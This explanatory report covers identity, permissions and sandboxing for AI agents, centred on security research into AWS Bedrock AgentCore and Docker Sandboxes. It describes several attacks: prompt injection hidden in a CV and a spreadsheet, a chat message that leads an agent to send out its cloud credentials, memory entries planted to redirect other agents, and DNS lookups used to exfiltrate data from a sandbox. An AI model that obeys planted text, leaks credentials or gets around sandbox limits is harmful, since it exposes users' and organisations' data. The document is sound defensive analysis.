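# Identity and permission scoping for AI agents in sandboxes, browsers and plugin frameworks

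## How an AI agent gets an identity and permissions

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses what to do next. The model receives a goal in ordinary language, picks a tool (such as a web search, a file reader, a command line or a mailbox), reads the result, and repeats this until it decides the job is finished. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) distinguishes agents from chatbots, which produce text, by their ability to act on outside services based on decisions the model makes along the way.

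When an agent calls a tool, it sends a service a request to open a file, send a message or change a line of code. The service must decide whether to carry out the request, and the decision depends on who is asking. Engineers have well-tried ways of handling this for people and ordinary programs, but practice for agents is still rough. The OpenID Foundation (2026), a standards body, told the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in March 2026 that current practice often violates foundational security principles. A month earlier, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) had asked on NIST's behalf, in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, how existing identity standards should apply to agents. They received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026).

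### Who is asking, and what they may do

When a service receives a request, authentication establishes who is making it and authorization determines what that party may do. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defined a principal as the entity to which a system grants authorizations, and therefore as its "unit of accountability". A principal can be a person, a program or an agent. If a system cannot tell two principals apart, it cannot give them different permissions, and its records cannot show which of them did what.

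A principal proves its identity with a credential, such as a password or a cryptographic key. Passwords suit programs badly because a password gives access to everything its owner can access and keeps working until someone changes it. Most services therefore issue access tokens, which are credentials limited in purpose and duration. The program attaches the token to each request. Most are bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post on agent identity, points out that a bearer token doesn't prove who is holding it, and that teams often leave tokens unprotected in configuration files and logs. The same is true of API keys, the fixed strings that many services give to developers. An API key usually gives access to the whole service, with no way to restrict an agent to part of it.

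OAuth is the standard that lets a person give a program a token for a service without sharing a password. The program sends the person to the service's own login page, where the service lists what the program is asking for. If the person agrees, the service issues a token that covers only those things. Each item on the list is a scope, a set of operations and resources that the token allows. A typical scope is "read your files" rather than "read this one file, until noon". NIST reports that concern about such coarse, fixed scopes led to a newer specification, Rich Authorization Requests, which allows finer ones.

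The OAuth consent screen is also designed for a person who knows what the program is about to do. In ordinary software, clicking a button is a clear and auditable sign of what the user wants. South observes that an agent may instead receive a photograph of an invoice and a spoken instruction, and has to infer from them how much authority it has.

Many programs run with no person present to consent. For these, an administrator creates a service account, which belongs to the program. Cloud platforms also use roles, which are named bundles of permissions that programs take on while they run. The platform gives short-lived tokens to any code running under a role, so nobody has to store a password. But all of that code gets every permission in the role, and NIST lists overly broad roles among the problems that organisations had not solved for their human staff before agents arrived.

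In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) distinguish the tool list in an agent's settings, which shows what the agent can call, from authorization, which determines which of those calls a service should honour. They add that permission at one boundary does not carry over to the next. For instance, an agent allowed to open a document is not necessarily allowed to send it to an outside company for processing, even when that would be the fastest way to finish the task.

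### What a sandbox limits

Much of an agent's work is running code, often code that the model has just written and no person has read. Developers therefore put the agent in a sandbox, an environment that limits which files, processes and network addresses the code can reach. A common form is a container that holds one project folder, hides the other programs on the machine and permits connections only to a short list of addresses. If the code deletes every file it can find, the damage is limited to the project folder. NIST suggests this isolation for agents on personal computers, where an agent would otherwise run with all the rights of its user's account.

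The sandbox controls whether an agent can connect to a service, but usually not what the agent does over that connection. Suppose the sandbox allows connections to a company's document store because the agent needs it, and the agent holds a token for every file there. The agent can then read, alter or delete any of those files without escaping the sandbox, because the token authorizes it to. Even a perfect sandbox would not narrow the token's permissions. That requires authorization, which limits what a credential can do at the service. Containment, which limits what code can reach from the machine it runs on, is still necessary because a token with narrow permissions would not stop bad code from wiping a laptop.

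Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary distinguishes complete isolation from confinement. Under complete isolation, no information or control passes between compartments. Under confinement, a borrowed program can access data, but the system ensures that it cannot release them. A sandbox with no network comes close to complete isolation, but an agent inside it cannot fetch anything from the document store. Once the sandbox's owner allows access to even one outside service, they are attempting confinement, which is much harder. The agent can leak anything it can read through any place it can write, such as a mailbox, a shared folder or a public code repository. If the token is in a file inside the sandbox, it can leak the same way, and a bearer token works equally well from somebody else's computer.

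### One request under three identities

Suppose Ana, who works in a company's finance department, asks an agent to summarise the draft budget, one file in an online document store. Her account there lets her open about 4,000 files, including payroll, and edit or delete most of them. Which of these files the agent can open, edit or delete depends on whose identity it uses.

The quickest method is to let the agent use Ana's identity and permissions. She gives it her password, or runs it on her laptop, where her programs already have access to the store. This is called impersonation, because the store treats the agent's requests as Ana's. The agent can open or delete any of the 4,000 files, although its task only requires reading one. When it opens the draft budget at 10:02, the log records that Ana opened it. If the agent also opens payroll, the log records that as Ana too, and she has no way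 to show that she didn't do it.

NIST says that sharing credentials with agents is already common, but objects that it destroys non-repudiation, the property that lets an organisation hold someone to an action because nobody else could have taken it. Banks and hospitals depend on that property. Sharing credentials is attractive because it needs no administrator and works with services that weren't designed for agents. NIST expects consumers to keep doing it until the secure method is also the easy one.

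Ana can reduce the risk a little by giving the agent a read-only token in her name, so that it can't delete anything. But if hers is the only name on the request, the log still shows only Ana, because restricting a token's scope doesn't change the identity attached to it.

Alternatively, the agent can have its own identity. For example, an administrator creates a service account called "finance-summaries" and grants it access to the department's folders. When the agent opens the draft budget, the store's log records the account name, so an auditor can tell that a program opened the file. Such an identity is opaque because the log does not show whom the agent was acting for, unless the agent keeps its own record that someone can match against the store's. If several agents share the account, the auditor also cannot tell which of them acted.

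The agent can also reach different data, which is possibly worse. The account has to serve everyone in the department, so it holds the permissions that the most senior of them might need, and the agent is no longer limited to what Ana can access. If the department has a folder on planned redundancies that Ana may not open, the agent can open it, and only the agent's own judgment about whether to answer her keeps her from learning what it contains.

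Separate identities for agents nevertheless have official backing. In May 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, CISA (2026), released joint guidance with five other agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. According to Enterprise Security Tech, the guidance recommends that organisations treat every agent as a distinct identity with tightly scoped privileges, and warns that a compromised agent with excessive permissions can approve payments or alter contracts while looking legitimate in the audit log. A separate identity helps an auditor know where to look in the log, but does not make the entry look suspicious.

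In the remaining arrangement, delegation, the agent acts for Ana under its own identity, and the request names both Ana and finance-summaries. (Standards differ on which token fields hold the names and how the agent obtains the token.) The store can check that Ana may open the file, that the company allows this agent to open it, and that the token covers the operation. It can refuse the request if any check fails. The agent cannot open the redundancy folder because Ana cannot. A properly scoped token covers only the draft budget, so the agent cannot open payroll either. The log records that finance-summaries opened the draft budget for Ana.

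South argues that delegation of this kind should replace impersonation, and the log alone is a strong reason to agree. However, naming both parties in the log only records what the agent does and doesn't limit its access. If Ana clicks through a consent screen that offers "all your files", the agent can reach every file that both of them may open, possibly including payroll. Delegation also requires the service to understand requests that involve two parties and apply the permissions of both. When the agent hands part of the job to another agent, the grant should be attenuated, meaning that the helper receives the same permissions or fewer. South lists the lack of clear mechanisms for this among the unsolved problems.

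In practice, agents move between these arrangements. The same software might index the department's folders overnight under its own account and answer Ana's question in the morning on her behalf. South notes this mix as a separate complication, since the permissions that suit the indexing job are wrong for answering Ana.

### Least privilege and the confused deputy

In Ana's example, the agent could do far more than the task required. The remedy is the principle of least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder put in its classic form: every program and every user should have only the privileges the job needs. They intended this to limit damage from accidents as much as from attacks. A program with fewer privileges can do less damage, and when something goes wrong, fewer programs could have caused it.

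The same paper compares two ways of recording who may do what. One is an access control list, which is kept with the object. The draft budget, for example, has a list of the principals who may open it, and the system looks up each one who asks. The other is a capability, an unforgeable ticket held by the program that names one object and proves that the holder may use it. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) traces capability-based security to work by Dennis and Van Horn in 1966. In their scheme, each computation runs with a list of capabilities and can use only the objects on that list. Each capability points to an object and states what the computation may do with it, such as read one segment of memory or read and write another.

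*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident that changed Hardy's mind about whether capabilities were only a tidier way to get the same result. It happened in about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers there used a compiler, a program that translates source code into something the machine can run, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler was in a system directory named SYSX. Tymshare wanted statistics on how people used the programming language, so it gave the compiler permission to write files in SYSX, where the compiler kept a statistics file. The company's billing records were also in SYSX.

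One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The operating system opened the file because the compiler had permission to write to it, even though the customer didn't, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy considers the obvious fixes and finds a problem with each. The compiler could refuse to write outside the customer's own directory, but customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse to write to any file in SYSX, but someone with legitimate access might want output there, and the directory did not have that name when the programmers wrote the code. It could refuse to write to the billing file, but then it would need a new exception for each sensitive file added later. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until the company gave the compiler an additional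 permission for an unrelated purpose.

The compiler, in Hardy's phrase, served "two masters". It held the customer's authority for writing the customer's output and its own authority for writing the statistics, but it had no way to specify which one to use for a given file. The operating system allowed access if either one permitted it. Security engineers now use "confused deputy" for a program that has permissions and can be steered by someone who lacks them. Ambient authority means permissions that apply automatically to everything a program does, without the program naming them for each request. The compiler's right to write in SYSX is a clear example.

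Tymshare first tried adding a system call that let a program state whose authority it was using. But some programs soon needed more than two authorities, and the rules for opening a file were already growing unwieldy (the last time Hardy wrote them down, they took fourteen "ands" and "ors"). Capabilities would avoid this problem. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the customer would supply one for the output file, chosen from those the customer already held. Because a capability both identifies a file and authorizes writing to it, a customer without one for the billing records could not trick the compiler into writing to them.

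When Ana's agent runs under its own service account, finance-summaries, it has the same problem as the compiler. If she asks about the redundancy plans, the store checks whether finance-summaries may read the file, not whether Ana may, and hands it over. Sending Ana's limits with the request fixes this, for much the same reason that the customer's ticket did.

### Why agents are harder to restrict

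Tymshare's compiler did the same few things on every run, so an engineer could have listed all the files it needed. Nobody can do that for an agent. Ana asks for a summary of the draft budget. The agent opens it, finds that the main table draws on a separate spreadsheet, and requests access to that too. The request seems reasonable, but the spreadsheet in turn refers to payroll. As Zhou and Zhang describe the general problem, programmers of conventional systems fix the sequence of calls in the code, whereas an agent assembles its sequence while it runs, so an initial grant has to allow useful discovery and still limit what follows. Booth and colleagues list among their open questions how to establish least privilege for an agent when its required actions "might not be fully predictable".

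Organisations have mostly given agents more access than they need. Noyan describes companies that deploy an agent with a fixed set of credentials covering everything its role might require. Human staff have long worked this way because no one could change a person's permissions for each task. An agent set up like this can use every credential during every task, including the many tasks that don't require it. NIST adds that agents try several routes to a goal faster than any employee could, and may find forgotten credentials along the way and use them to gain further access.

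The opposite policy is to ask the user before each new step. This works until people start clicking "allow" without reading, after which their approvals no longer show that they agree to the step. NIST compares the effect to an attack on login systems in which an intruder sends approval prompts to someone's phone until the victim accepts one. Approvals can also become outdated before the agent acts. A user may approve an email to a colleague who has left the project by the time the agent sends it, and Zhou and Zhang argue that checking only the first call cannot catch this.

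Agents also have a problem that the compiler in Hardy's story did not. The compiler treated a file name only as a file name, and text inside a customer's program could not change its task. A language model receives its user's request and the contents of the files it reads as one stream of text. In a prompt injection attack, someone exploits this by placing text in data that the agent will read, and the agent follows it as though its user had written it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruitment system that scores CVs. An applicant with no access to the system itself hides a sentence in their CV telling it to approve them, and the model does so.

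Databases once had a similar weakness. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a form field meant for a name, and the database executes it. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending commands and data to the database through separate channels. David C doubts that language models will ever have an equivalent defense, because a model only predicts the next piece of text and doesn't distinguish instructions from data. Training and filters lower the success rate of attacks but don't bring it to zero. He therefore calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy" and advises designers to assume that an attacker who can get text in front of the model has direct access to every tool the model can call.

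Suppose someone plants an instruction in the draft budget for the agent to fetch payroll and email it to an outside address. If the agent is using Ana's login, or a service account that covers the department, it can do both. If it holds a token for the draft budget alone, the request for payroll fails, even if the planted text has completely misled the model. The agent could still email out the budget if it has a mail tool, and it could still write Ana a false summary, which no access control would catch.

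Capabilities also need adapting for agents. In the classical designs, a program holds its own tickets and decides which to use and which to pass on, which is safe as long as the program's code is sound. But an agent that holds tickets for both the budget and payroll can pick the wrong one because of an instruction in a document it reads. Noyan concludes that trusted components outside the agent have to decide what it may hold, and in the design he tests, they do so before the task begins. The design assumes these components can be trusted. One of them is a separate model that predicts the necessary permissions from a description of the task, and Noyan acknowledges that an attacker who can insert text into that description can get the model to grant too much.

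David C relays a stricter rule from an online exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model is processing text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. An agent reading email from strangers would then have only the privileges its user would give to strangers. The rule is hard to fault on security, but it would rule out much of what people want agents for. For example, an assistant that reads a supplier's email and then updates the user's calendar is acting on a stranger's text with the user's privileges.

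## Amazon Bedrock AgentCore: a role handed to whatever runs in the sandbox

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is the platform on which Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs its customers' agents, which get their permissions from cloud roles. AWS released a preview in July 2025. Over the next fifteen months, researchers at four security companies found ways for someone else to take over an agent's role, and two of the companies found default roles that granted access well beyond the agent itself.

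### How code in the sandbox gets the role

AgentCore has four kinds of resource that can run code. A Runtime hosts the customer's own agent program. A Harness is a Runtime with a ready-made agent loop on top, so the customer only has to choose a model and tools. A Code Interpreter runs code that an agent has written, and a Custom Browser is a web browser that an agent can control. According to BeyondTrust's *AWS AgentCore Privilege Escalation*, each of the four runs in a microVM, a small virtual machine that isolates its code from everything outside, and can have an execution role, which it uses to call other AWS services such as file storage.

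The code needs credentials to use the role. AgentCore takes on the role, obtains temporary credentials and delivers them to a metadata service inside the microVM. The service is a small web server at a fixed internal address. The agent's program fetches the credentials from it, uses them in requests to AWS, and fetches new ones when they expire. AWS's ordinary rented servers have worked this way for years.

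The metadata service doesn't check which program is requesting credentials. The customer's agent can get them, but so can a library the agent loaded, or code the model wrote after reading a stranger's spreadsheet. This matters less on an ordinary server, where the owner chose most of the software. A Code Interpreter exists to run code that nobody has reviewed, and the role's permissions are ambient authority for all of it.

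People with access to the AWS account have a more direct route. BeyondTrust found that a single permission lets its holder run commands as administrator inside a Runtime or Harness, alongside the agent. These commands bypass the model, so its safety rules don't apply. AWS's ready-made policy for full access to AgentCore includes this permission.

The credentials also work outside the microVM. In "sandbox" network mode, a Code Interpreter cannot reach most AWS services. Sonrai Security's *Sandboxed to Compromised* reports that the interpreter still has its role in this mode, so someone who copies the credentials out can use them from another computer, where the network limits don't apply. Once the credentials leak, the role is as dangerous as it would be without a sandbox, even if the sandbox blocks most of its permissions.

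### What the starter toolkit's role allowed

AWS's starter toolkit is a command-line program for deploying agents. One command creates the Runtime, a memory store for the agent's conversations, a repository for its container image (the package that holds its program and files) and an execution role. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found wildcards in the role's policy. Each line of an AWS policy lists actions and the resources on which the role may perform them. A wildcard, written as an asterisk, in place of a resource's name covers every resource of that type, including ones that don't exist yet.

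Because of the wildcards, an agent deployed with the toolkit could read and alter the memory of every other agent in the account. It could download any container image, including images for software unrelated to agents. It could also run code in any Code Interpreter and invoke any other agent's Runtime. Unit 42 called this combination "Agent God Mode". Mitigant's *AgentCore or AgentSore* lists the same four grants and concludes that together they let any agent completely compromise the others.

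An attacker who wants to open another agent's memory needs the memory's ID, which ends in random characters and would be hard to guess. Unit 42 used the permission to download images to get the target agent's image, and found the memory ID in a file of saved settings. With the ID, an attacker could read the target's past conversations or insert false ones.

The ID gave no protection because it only names the memory. It is not a credential or a capability, so developers have no particular reason to keep it out of settings files. The role was supposed to restrict who could open the memory, but it allowed every agent to do so.

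Access through a Code Interpreter is harder to spot because the interpreter acts under its own execution role, not the role of the agent that called it. Suppose the company where Ana works moves finance-summaries, the agent from the earlier example, to AgentCore and gives it no access to payroll. The payroll team has a Code Interpreter whose role can read the payroll files. If finance-summaries can invoke that interpreter, it can send a short program that reads the files and returns their contents. The storage service allows the request because it comes from the interpreter's role. An auditor who read only the storage permissions of finance-summaries would conclude that it can't open payroll. The interpreter is a confused deputy like Hardy's compiler, but no trick is needed because it is designed to run the caller's code.

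Sonrai Security's *AWS AgentCore* explains that anyone who can invoke a Code Interpreter, whether or not they are an agent, effectively holds its role. Owners of many other sensitive AWS resources can attach a resource policy, which lists who may use the resource, but AgentCore didn't support these policies when Sonrai tested it. The payroll team would have had to check every role in the account for permission to invoke their interpreter, or ask whoever ran the company's whole AWS organisation to set a rule denying that permission to everyone else.

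### One policy line in an account with 20 agents

Suppose the company runs 20 agents in one AWS account, each with its own role and memory. One is finance-summaries, and another is a public chatbot that answers customers' questions. All 20 came from the starter toolkit, so the memory line in each role's policy ends in `memory/*`.

Each of the 20 agents can open all 20 memories but needs only one, so 380 of the 400 agent-memory pairs the account allows are unnecessary. Anyone who takes over the public chatbot can read every agent's conversations, including the finance agent's. If the line in the chatbot's role ended in `memory/chatbot-mem`, the name of its own memory, the attacker could open only that memory. Limiting every role this way would leave only the 20 necessary pairs.

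Suppose only the finance team fixes its role. The finance agent can no longer open the other 19 memories, but its own memory is as exposed as before because the other 19 roles still grant access to it. The number of agent-memory pairs with access falls only from 400 to 381. A resource policy on the finance memory would have let the team protect it without the other teams' help. Without one, the memory's safety depends on the least secure of the other 19 agents. If somebody deploys a 21st agent, the existing wildcards give other agents access to its memory without anyone deciding to grant it.

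Narrowing the memory line isn't enough if the other wildcards stay. The chatbot could no longer open the finance memory directly, but with `runtime/*` in its role it could still invoke the finance-summaries agent with a prompt about the agent's conversations with Ana. The agent would then open its own memory, as its own role allows.

### From one chat message to every agent in the region

Unit 42 started from an agent that an attacker had already compromised. The security company Zenity Labs showed that a chat message could be enough to compromise one. *AgentCorruption* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes how the company's researchers built a simple agent with an ordinary tool for making web requests. In the chat, they asked it to fetch its credentials from the metadata service and send them to their server, and it did. The attack required no bug in the agent's program. An attacker could have used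 a public support chatbot with the same kind of tool in the same way.

The default role behind these credentials gave access to AgentCore resources across the whole AWS region. The researchers used it to download other agents' source code, call internal agents never meant for the public, and read private conversations. The role could also list the account's log groups, which revealed every agent and memory ID in the region, so the researchers didn't need to search an image for memory IDs. It could also retrieve stored API keys and OAuth secrets for connected services, which extended the damage to systems outside AWS.

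The researchers then wrote entries into other agents' long-term memory, instructing each agent to fetch instructions from an address the researchers controlled before answering anyone. Such an entry stays until someone finds it, whereas stolen credentials expire within hours. Meanwhile, users go on talking to what looks like the company's own agent. Anyone who can write to an agent's memory can in effect inject prompts into all its later conversations, so write permission deserves at least as much caution as read permission. Spcnet.it's *AgentCorruption* (2026) says that nobody had seen attackers use the chain outside the research.

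AWS changed the metadata service in February 2026. The older version returned credentials in response to one plain web request. The newer version requires the caller to first get a session token with a different kind of request. Many simple tools can't do this, but a program that can run arbitrary code can make both requests. BeyondTrust later read credentials through the newer version in all four kinds of resource. The change made credentials harder to obtain, but what an attacker could do with them still depended on how broad the role was.

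### Flaws that needed a role to matter

Attackers also had routes that didn't depend on manipulating a model. On 28 September 2026, BeyondTrust published two flaws in AgentCore's Python software development kit (SDK), the library that developers use to build on the platform. Both were in a function that installs software packages in a Code Interpreter (Mascellino, 2026, *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials*). The function built its installation command from the package names it received, so an attacker could insert another command through a specially written name. AWS's first fix, in version 1.6.1, replaced a list of forbidden characters with a stricter check. BeyondTrust found a way past that too, and AWS closed it in version 1.18.1.

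An attacker could obtain credentials this way only if three conditions were met. The attacker had to influence the package names passed to the function, for example through a file in a code repository that the agent was working on. The customer had to be using a vulnerable version of the SDK, and the Code Interpreter had to be a custom one with an execution role. The microVM's isolation held throughout, so without a role the attacker's commands would have run in a machine with no AWS credentials to steal. A customer could therefore have prevented the theft by not giving the interpreter a role, even without knowing about the flaws.

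Other attack routes had the same limit. The Hacker News' *AWS, Google, and Vercel Agent Flaws Let Attackers Trigger Tools* (2026) describes a flaw in the AgentCore Harness that let a logged-in user run a tool without calling the model, by sending a message formatted like the model's own tool request. The possible damage depended on what the agent's tools could do. AWS fixed the flaw by 31 July 2026. AWS's *CVE-2026-4269* (2026) reports that the starter toolkit did not check who owned a storage location it used while building an agent, so an outsider could insert code that would later run in the Runtime.

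BeyondTrust had also found, in research published in March 2026, that code in the Code Interpreter's sandbox mode could communicate with outside servers. The mode blocked ordinary connections but allowed lookups in the domain name system (DNS), which translates website names into network addresses. A lookup eventually reaches a server run by the name's owner, so code in the sandbox can send data in the names it looks up and receive instructions in the replies. In the demonstration, text hidden in a spreadsheet altered the code an agent wrote. The interpreter then listed the account's storage and sent out files containing personal and financial data, while still reporting that its network access was off.

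The researchers could read those files because the interpreter's role had permission to read them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Flaw in AWS Bedrock Code Interpreter Raises Alarms* adds that interpreters sometimes get roles designed for other parts of AgentCore. For example, the starter toolkit's default role could include full access to the customer's DynamoDB databases and everything in AWS Secrets Manager, and read access to all the customer's file storage.

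### What the logs record by default

By default, CloudTrail, AWS's main log of requests, records when someone creates an AgentCore resource and gives it a role. According to BeyondTrust, it doesn't record by default when someone runs code in a Code Interpreter, opens a browser session or sends a command directly to a Runtime. Customers have to turn this logging on, and Sonrai notes that AWS charges for storing the logs. Sonrai describes using an interpreter's role as a role assumption that isn't logged by default.

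Even with the extra logging on, CloudTrail records who made a request, when, from what network address and to which resource, but not the code or command they sent. AWS automatically creates a separate log for each Runtime and Harness, and this log includes the text of direct commands. A Code Interpreter has no such log unless the customer sets one up. For a Custom Browser, AWS offers only records of session usage, so BeyondTrust concludes that AWS cannot see credential theft inside the session.

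Requests made with stolen credentials carry the name of the agent's role. Mascellino reports BeyondTrust's warning that these requests can look like the application's normal activity. The role is an opaque identity even when only one agent uses it, because requests carry the same name whether they come from the agent's own program, code planted in it, or an outsider with a copy of its credentials.

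### AWS's replies

AWS fixed the flaws in its software and gave them public identifiers. It acted more slowly on broad permissions and the sandbox's network access, and disputed that these were vulnerabilities. The dates below come from the researchers' timelines, except the date of Unit 42's publication, which comes from SecureW2's *AWS Bedrock 'Agent God Mode'*.

| Finding | Report to AWS | Publication | What AWS changed |
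|---|---|---|---|
| DNS lookups from sandbox mode | September 2025 | 16 March 2026 | Documentation |
| Wildcards in the starter toolkit's role | 17 November 2025 | 8 April 2026 | Documentation |
| Credentials available through a chat | 25 December 2025 | 8 October 2026 | Newer metadata service, 14 February 2026 |
| Default role covering a whole region | 12 January 2026 | 8 October 2026 | Narrower role, between 22 June and 29 September 2026 |

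AWS told Unit 42 that the toolkit's automatically created roles have "a flat permission structure" at odds with least privilege, and that production systems should never use them. Its documentation now warns that the roles are for development and testing. When Zenity reported the metadata access, AWS closed the report as "informative", and a spokesperson later described the research as showing "expected and documented behavior". According to The Hacker News, AWS also considered the DNS lookups intended functionality, and advised customers who need complete isolation to run interpreters in their own private network with a DNS firewall.

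AWS has a fair point about the metadata service. A program must receive credentials to use a role, and customers could always write narrower roles. Cornelißen, from the customer's perspective, likewise observes that a narrow role would have limited the damage to the one agent. The reply on DNS is weaker. AWS may have had good reasons to permit lookups, but customers can't be expected to plan for lookups when the sandbox reports that network access is off.

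The defense of the default roles is the least convincing. The starter toolkit exists so that developers can deploy an agent without learning how AWS permissions work, and those developers are the least likely to notice a wildcard. AWS added the warning only after Unit 42's report. AWS also left the role Zenity reported in January unchanged for more than five months before removing its permissions to call other agents, read private conversations and access Secrets Manager. If AWS could remove these permissions from the default role, agents in general did not need them.

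### Narrowing the role

The simplest remedy is to create no role where none is needed. Code Interpreters and Custom Browsers can run without one, and BeyondTrust recommends this whenever the work inside them doesn't involve AWS services. An interpreter that only draws charts from a table the agent sends it has no use for a role. Runtimes and Harnesses must have one, so for those the customer has to write a narrow policy for each agent. (Other products keep credentials outside the sandbox with a credential proxy, the subject of the next section.)

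AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* recommends starting with no permissions and adding what each task requires. An AWS tool can draft a policy from logs of what an agent has used. Such a policy is much better than a wildcard, but an agent that chooses its own steps may later need permissions it hasn't used before. AWS warns against adding a permission after each refusal without checking whether the agent's request was justified.

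A permission boundary guards against mistakes in those policies. A role with a boundary can do only what both its policy and the boundary allow. If the company put a boundary without Secrets Manager on all its agent roles, a policy granting those roles access to every stored secret would have no effect. The boundary still applies if someone later widens the policy.

Session policies narrow access further for a single task. A program that takes on a role can ask for credentials limited to part of what the role allows, and AWS advises making them expire after 15 to 60 minutes. For Ana's request, finance-summaries could get credentials that open only the draft budget, even though the role can open the whole department's folder. But if the execution role can open the folder, planted code can use the credentials in the metadata service to open all of it. Session policies therefore offer little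 protection against an attacker unless the execution role has almost no permissions and a trusted component outside the microVM issues the credentials for each task.

An AWS policy can also require requests to come from an approved private network. For agents that run in such a network, this would prevent someone from using stolen credentials on their own computer, as Zenity's researchers did. An attacker could still make the same requests through the compromised agent.

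All of these measures limit the agent without regard to who is using it. AgentCore Identity, a service within the platform, gives each agent an identity separate from its execution role and can pass along the user's identity. Help Net Security's *AWS limits AI agents' data access, even when manipulated* (2026) describes AWS's example, in which sales and finance staff share one agent. The Runtime checks the employee's token before the request reaches the agent, and the databases behind it return only records for that employee's department. For document collections, the example relies on a weaker check, a filter in the application, and AWS recommends separate collections where a customer needs stricter isolation. Observer's *Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want* (2026) reports that AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, wrote in November 2026 that an agent working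 for an employee should have at most that employee's permissions, and often fewer.

AgentCore's Policy service applies rules to an agent's tool calls from outside the agent's code. In Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (2026), security specialists from AWS and the SANS Institute, a training organisation, argue that because instructions to a model can fail, a separate policy engine should check each call and refuse any that no rule allows. They suggest writing the rules in a language such as Cedar, which AgentCore Policy uses. Such a rule could prevent finance-summaries from emailing a document outside the company, even if text it had read led it to try. It would not stop someone who had copied the role's credentials from calling AWS storage directly, because those requests never pass through the agent's tools. Customers who adopt Policy therefore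 still have to narrow the execution role.

AWS added to these services at its annual conference in December 2026. ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* (2026) reports that a new product, IAM for Agents, gives every agent and sub-agent a verifiable identity with its own credentials. The Standard's *Amazon bets on trust to get businesses using AI agents* reports that another, Greenlight, checks each action against the company's rules with the rigor of a mathematical proof. Madelein van der Hout, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Observer that customers should still have independent ways to test such controls when one provider supplies the infrastructure, the agent's runtime and the security. She also noted that large companies run agents on several clouds and in other vendors' applications, and doubted that the industry had worked out how to govern them together.

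## Docker Sandboxes: keeping credentials outside the sandbox

AgentCore delivers a role's credentials into the microVM, where any code can retrieve them. Docker Sandboxes, a tool for running coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, also puts each agent in a microVM, either on the developer's computer or in the cloud, but it is designed to keep credentials outside. A credential proxy adds them to the agent's requests after they leave the microVM. In November 2026, Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998*, a post by the security researcher Peyton Kennedy, described a flaw that let an attacker collect the credentials without breaking out of the microVM.

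### Why keys should not sit next to the agent

Developers have long given programs keys through environment variables, which are named values that a program receives when it starts and normally passes on to every program it starts. This was a tolerable risk while the developer chose what to run. But a coding agent installs packages, runs their setup scripts and executes code it has just written, and all of that software can read the keys. The agent can read them too, and text it has read may lead it to print them or send them somewhere.

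Attackers already use coding agents to look for credentials. In August 2025, the s1ngularity campaign spread through poisoned packages on npm, the main public library of JavaScript code. According to Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories The 29 Million Secret Problem*, a script in the packages searched for settings files, SSH keys (used to log in to other machines) and access tokens. If the machine had an AI coding agent installed, the script had the agent do the search. This was convenient because an agent running directly on a developer's computer can usually read whatever the developer can.

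The owner of a leaked key may have very little time to react. Billy Tsouvalas and Nick Nikiforakis of Stony Brook University planted decoy keys in 300 public container images. Help Net Security's *Bots exploited leaked AWS key from Docker image in under 8 seconds* (2026) reports that in the first round, bots used more than half of the AWS keys within a minute of publication and all of them within 15 minutes. Bots ran a few tests with the OpenAI keys, then stopped for weeks. About a month after the last image was published, one key received 143 requests in less than a day, which emptied the account. In the second round, some of the OpenAI and Anthropic keys had restricted permissions, and nobody used any tokens with those. The speeds don't apply to keys inside a private sandbox, which are harder to find than keys in a public image. The finding about restricted keys probably still applies,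 because a thief gains little from a key that can't do much.

A credential can also end up in a sandbox by accident. This happened until April 2026 at Daytona, a company that rents out sandboxes for agents. When customers connected to a sandbox with Daytona's tools, the credential that authenticated them was passed to a process inside the sandbox and stayed in its memory. Daytona's default setup let any user of the sandbox become its administrator without a password, so anyone with a command line there could read the credential. Daytona's *Security Advisory* (2026) states that a stolen credential had every permission of the account that launched the sandbox. It gave access to the organisation's other sandboxes and the files in them.

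The customer needed the credential only to get access to the sandbox, and the code inside had no use for it. Within five hours of a researcher's report, Daytona fixed the flaw by having a proxy remove the credential before the request reaches the sandbox. The company saw no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw, but it couldn't rule out a theft because requests made with a stolen credential would have looked like normal traffic in its logs. It therefore told affected customers to replace their keys.

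Docker added SSH access to its sandboxes on 24 July 2026. Five days later, it released a fix because SSH sessions were copying developers' environment variables into the sandbox, including keys for Anthropic, OpenAI and GitHub. Each new way of connecting to a sandbox is another way for keys to get in, so keeping them out takes continual work.

### From placeholder to real key

Take Ben, a developer at the company where Ana works. He runs a coding agent in a Docker sandbox on his laptop, and the agent needs to call one of Anthropic's models. Ben stores his Anthropic API key once, in the laptop's keychain, the operating system's protected store for passwords. From there, Docker's *Manage credentials* describes the following sequence:

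1. Inside the sandbox, the agent finds the text "proxy-managed" where it expects a key. This placeholder is the same for everyone and opens nothing.
2. The agent writes an ordinary request to Anthropic and puts the placeholder in the header, the part of a web request that carries the sender's credentials.
3. The request leaves the microVM and arrives at the proxy, a program running on Ben's laptop outside the sandbox.
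4. The proxy checks whether the request's destination belongs to a service for which it should supply a credential.
5. If it does, the proxy fetches the real key, writes it over the placeholder and forwards the request.

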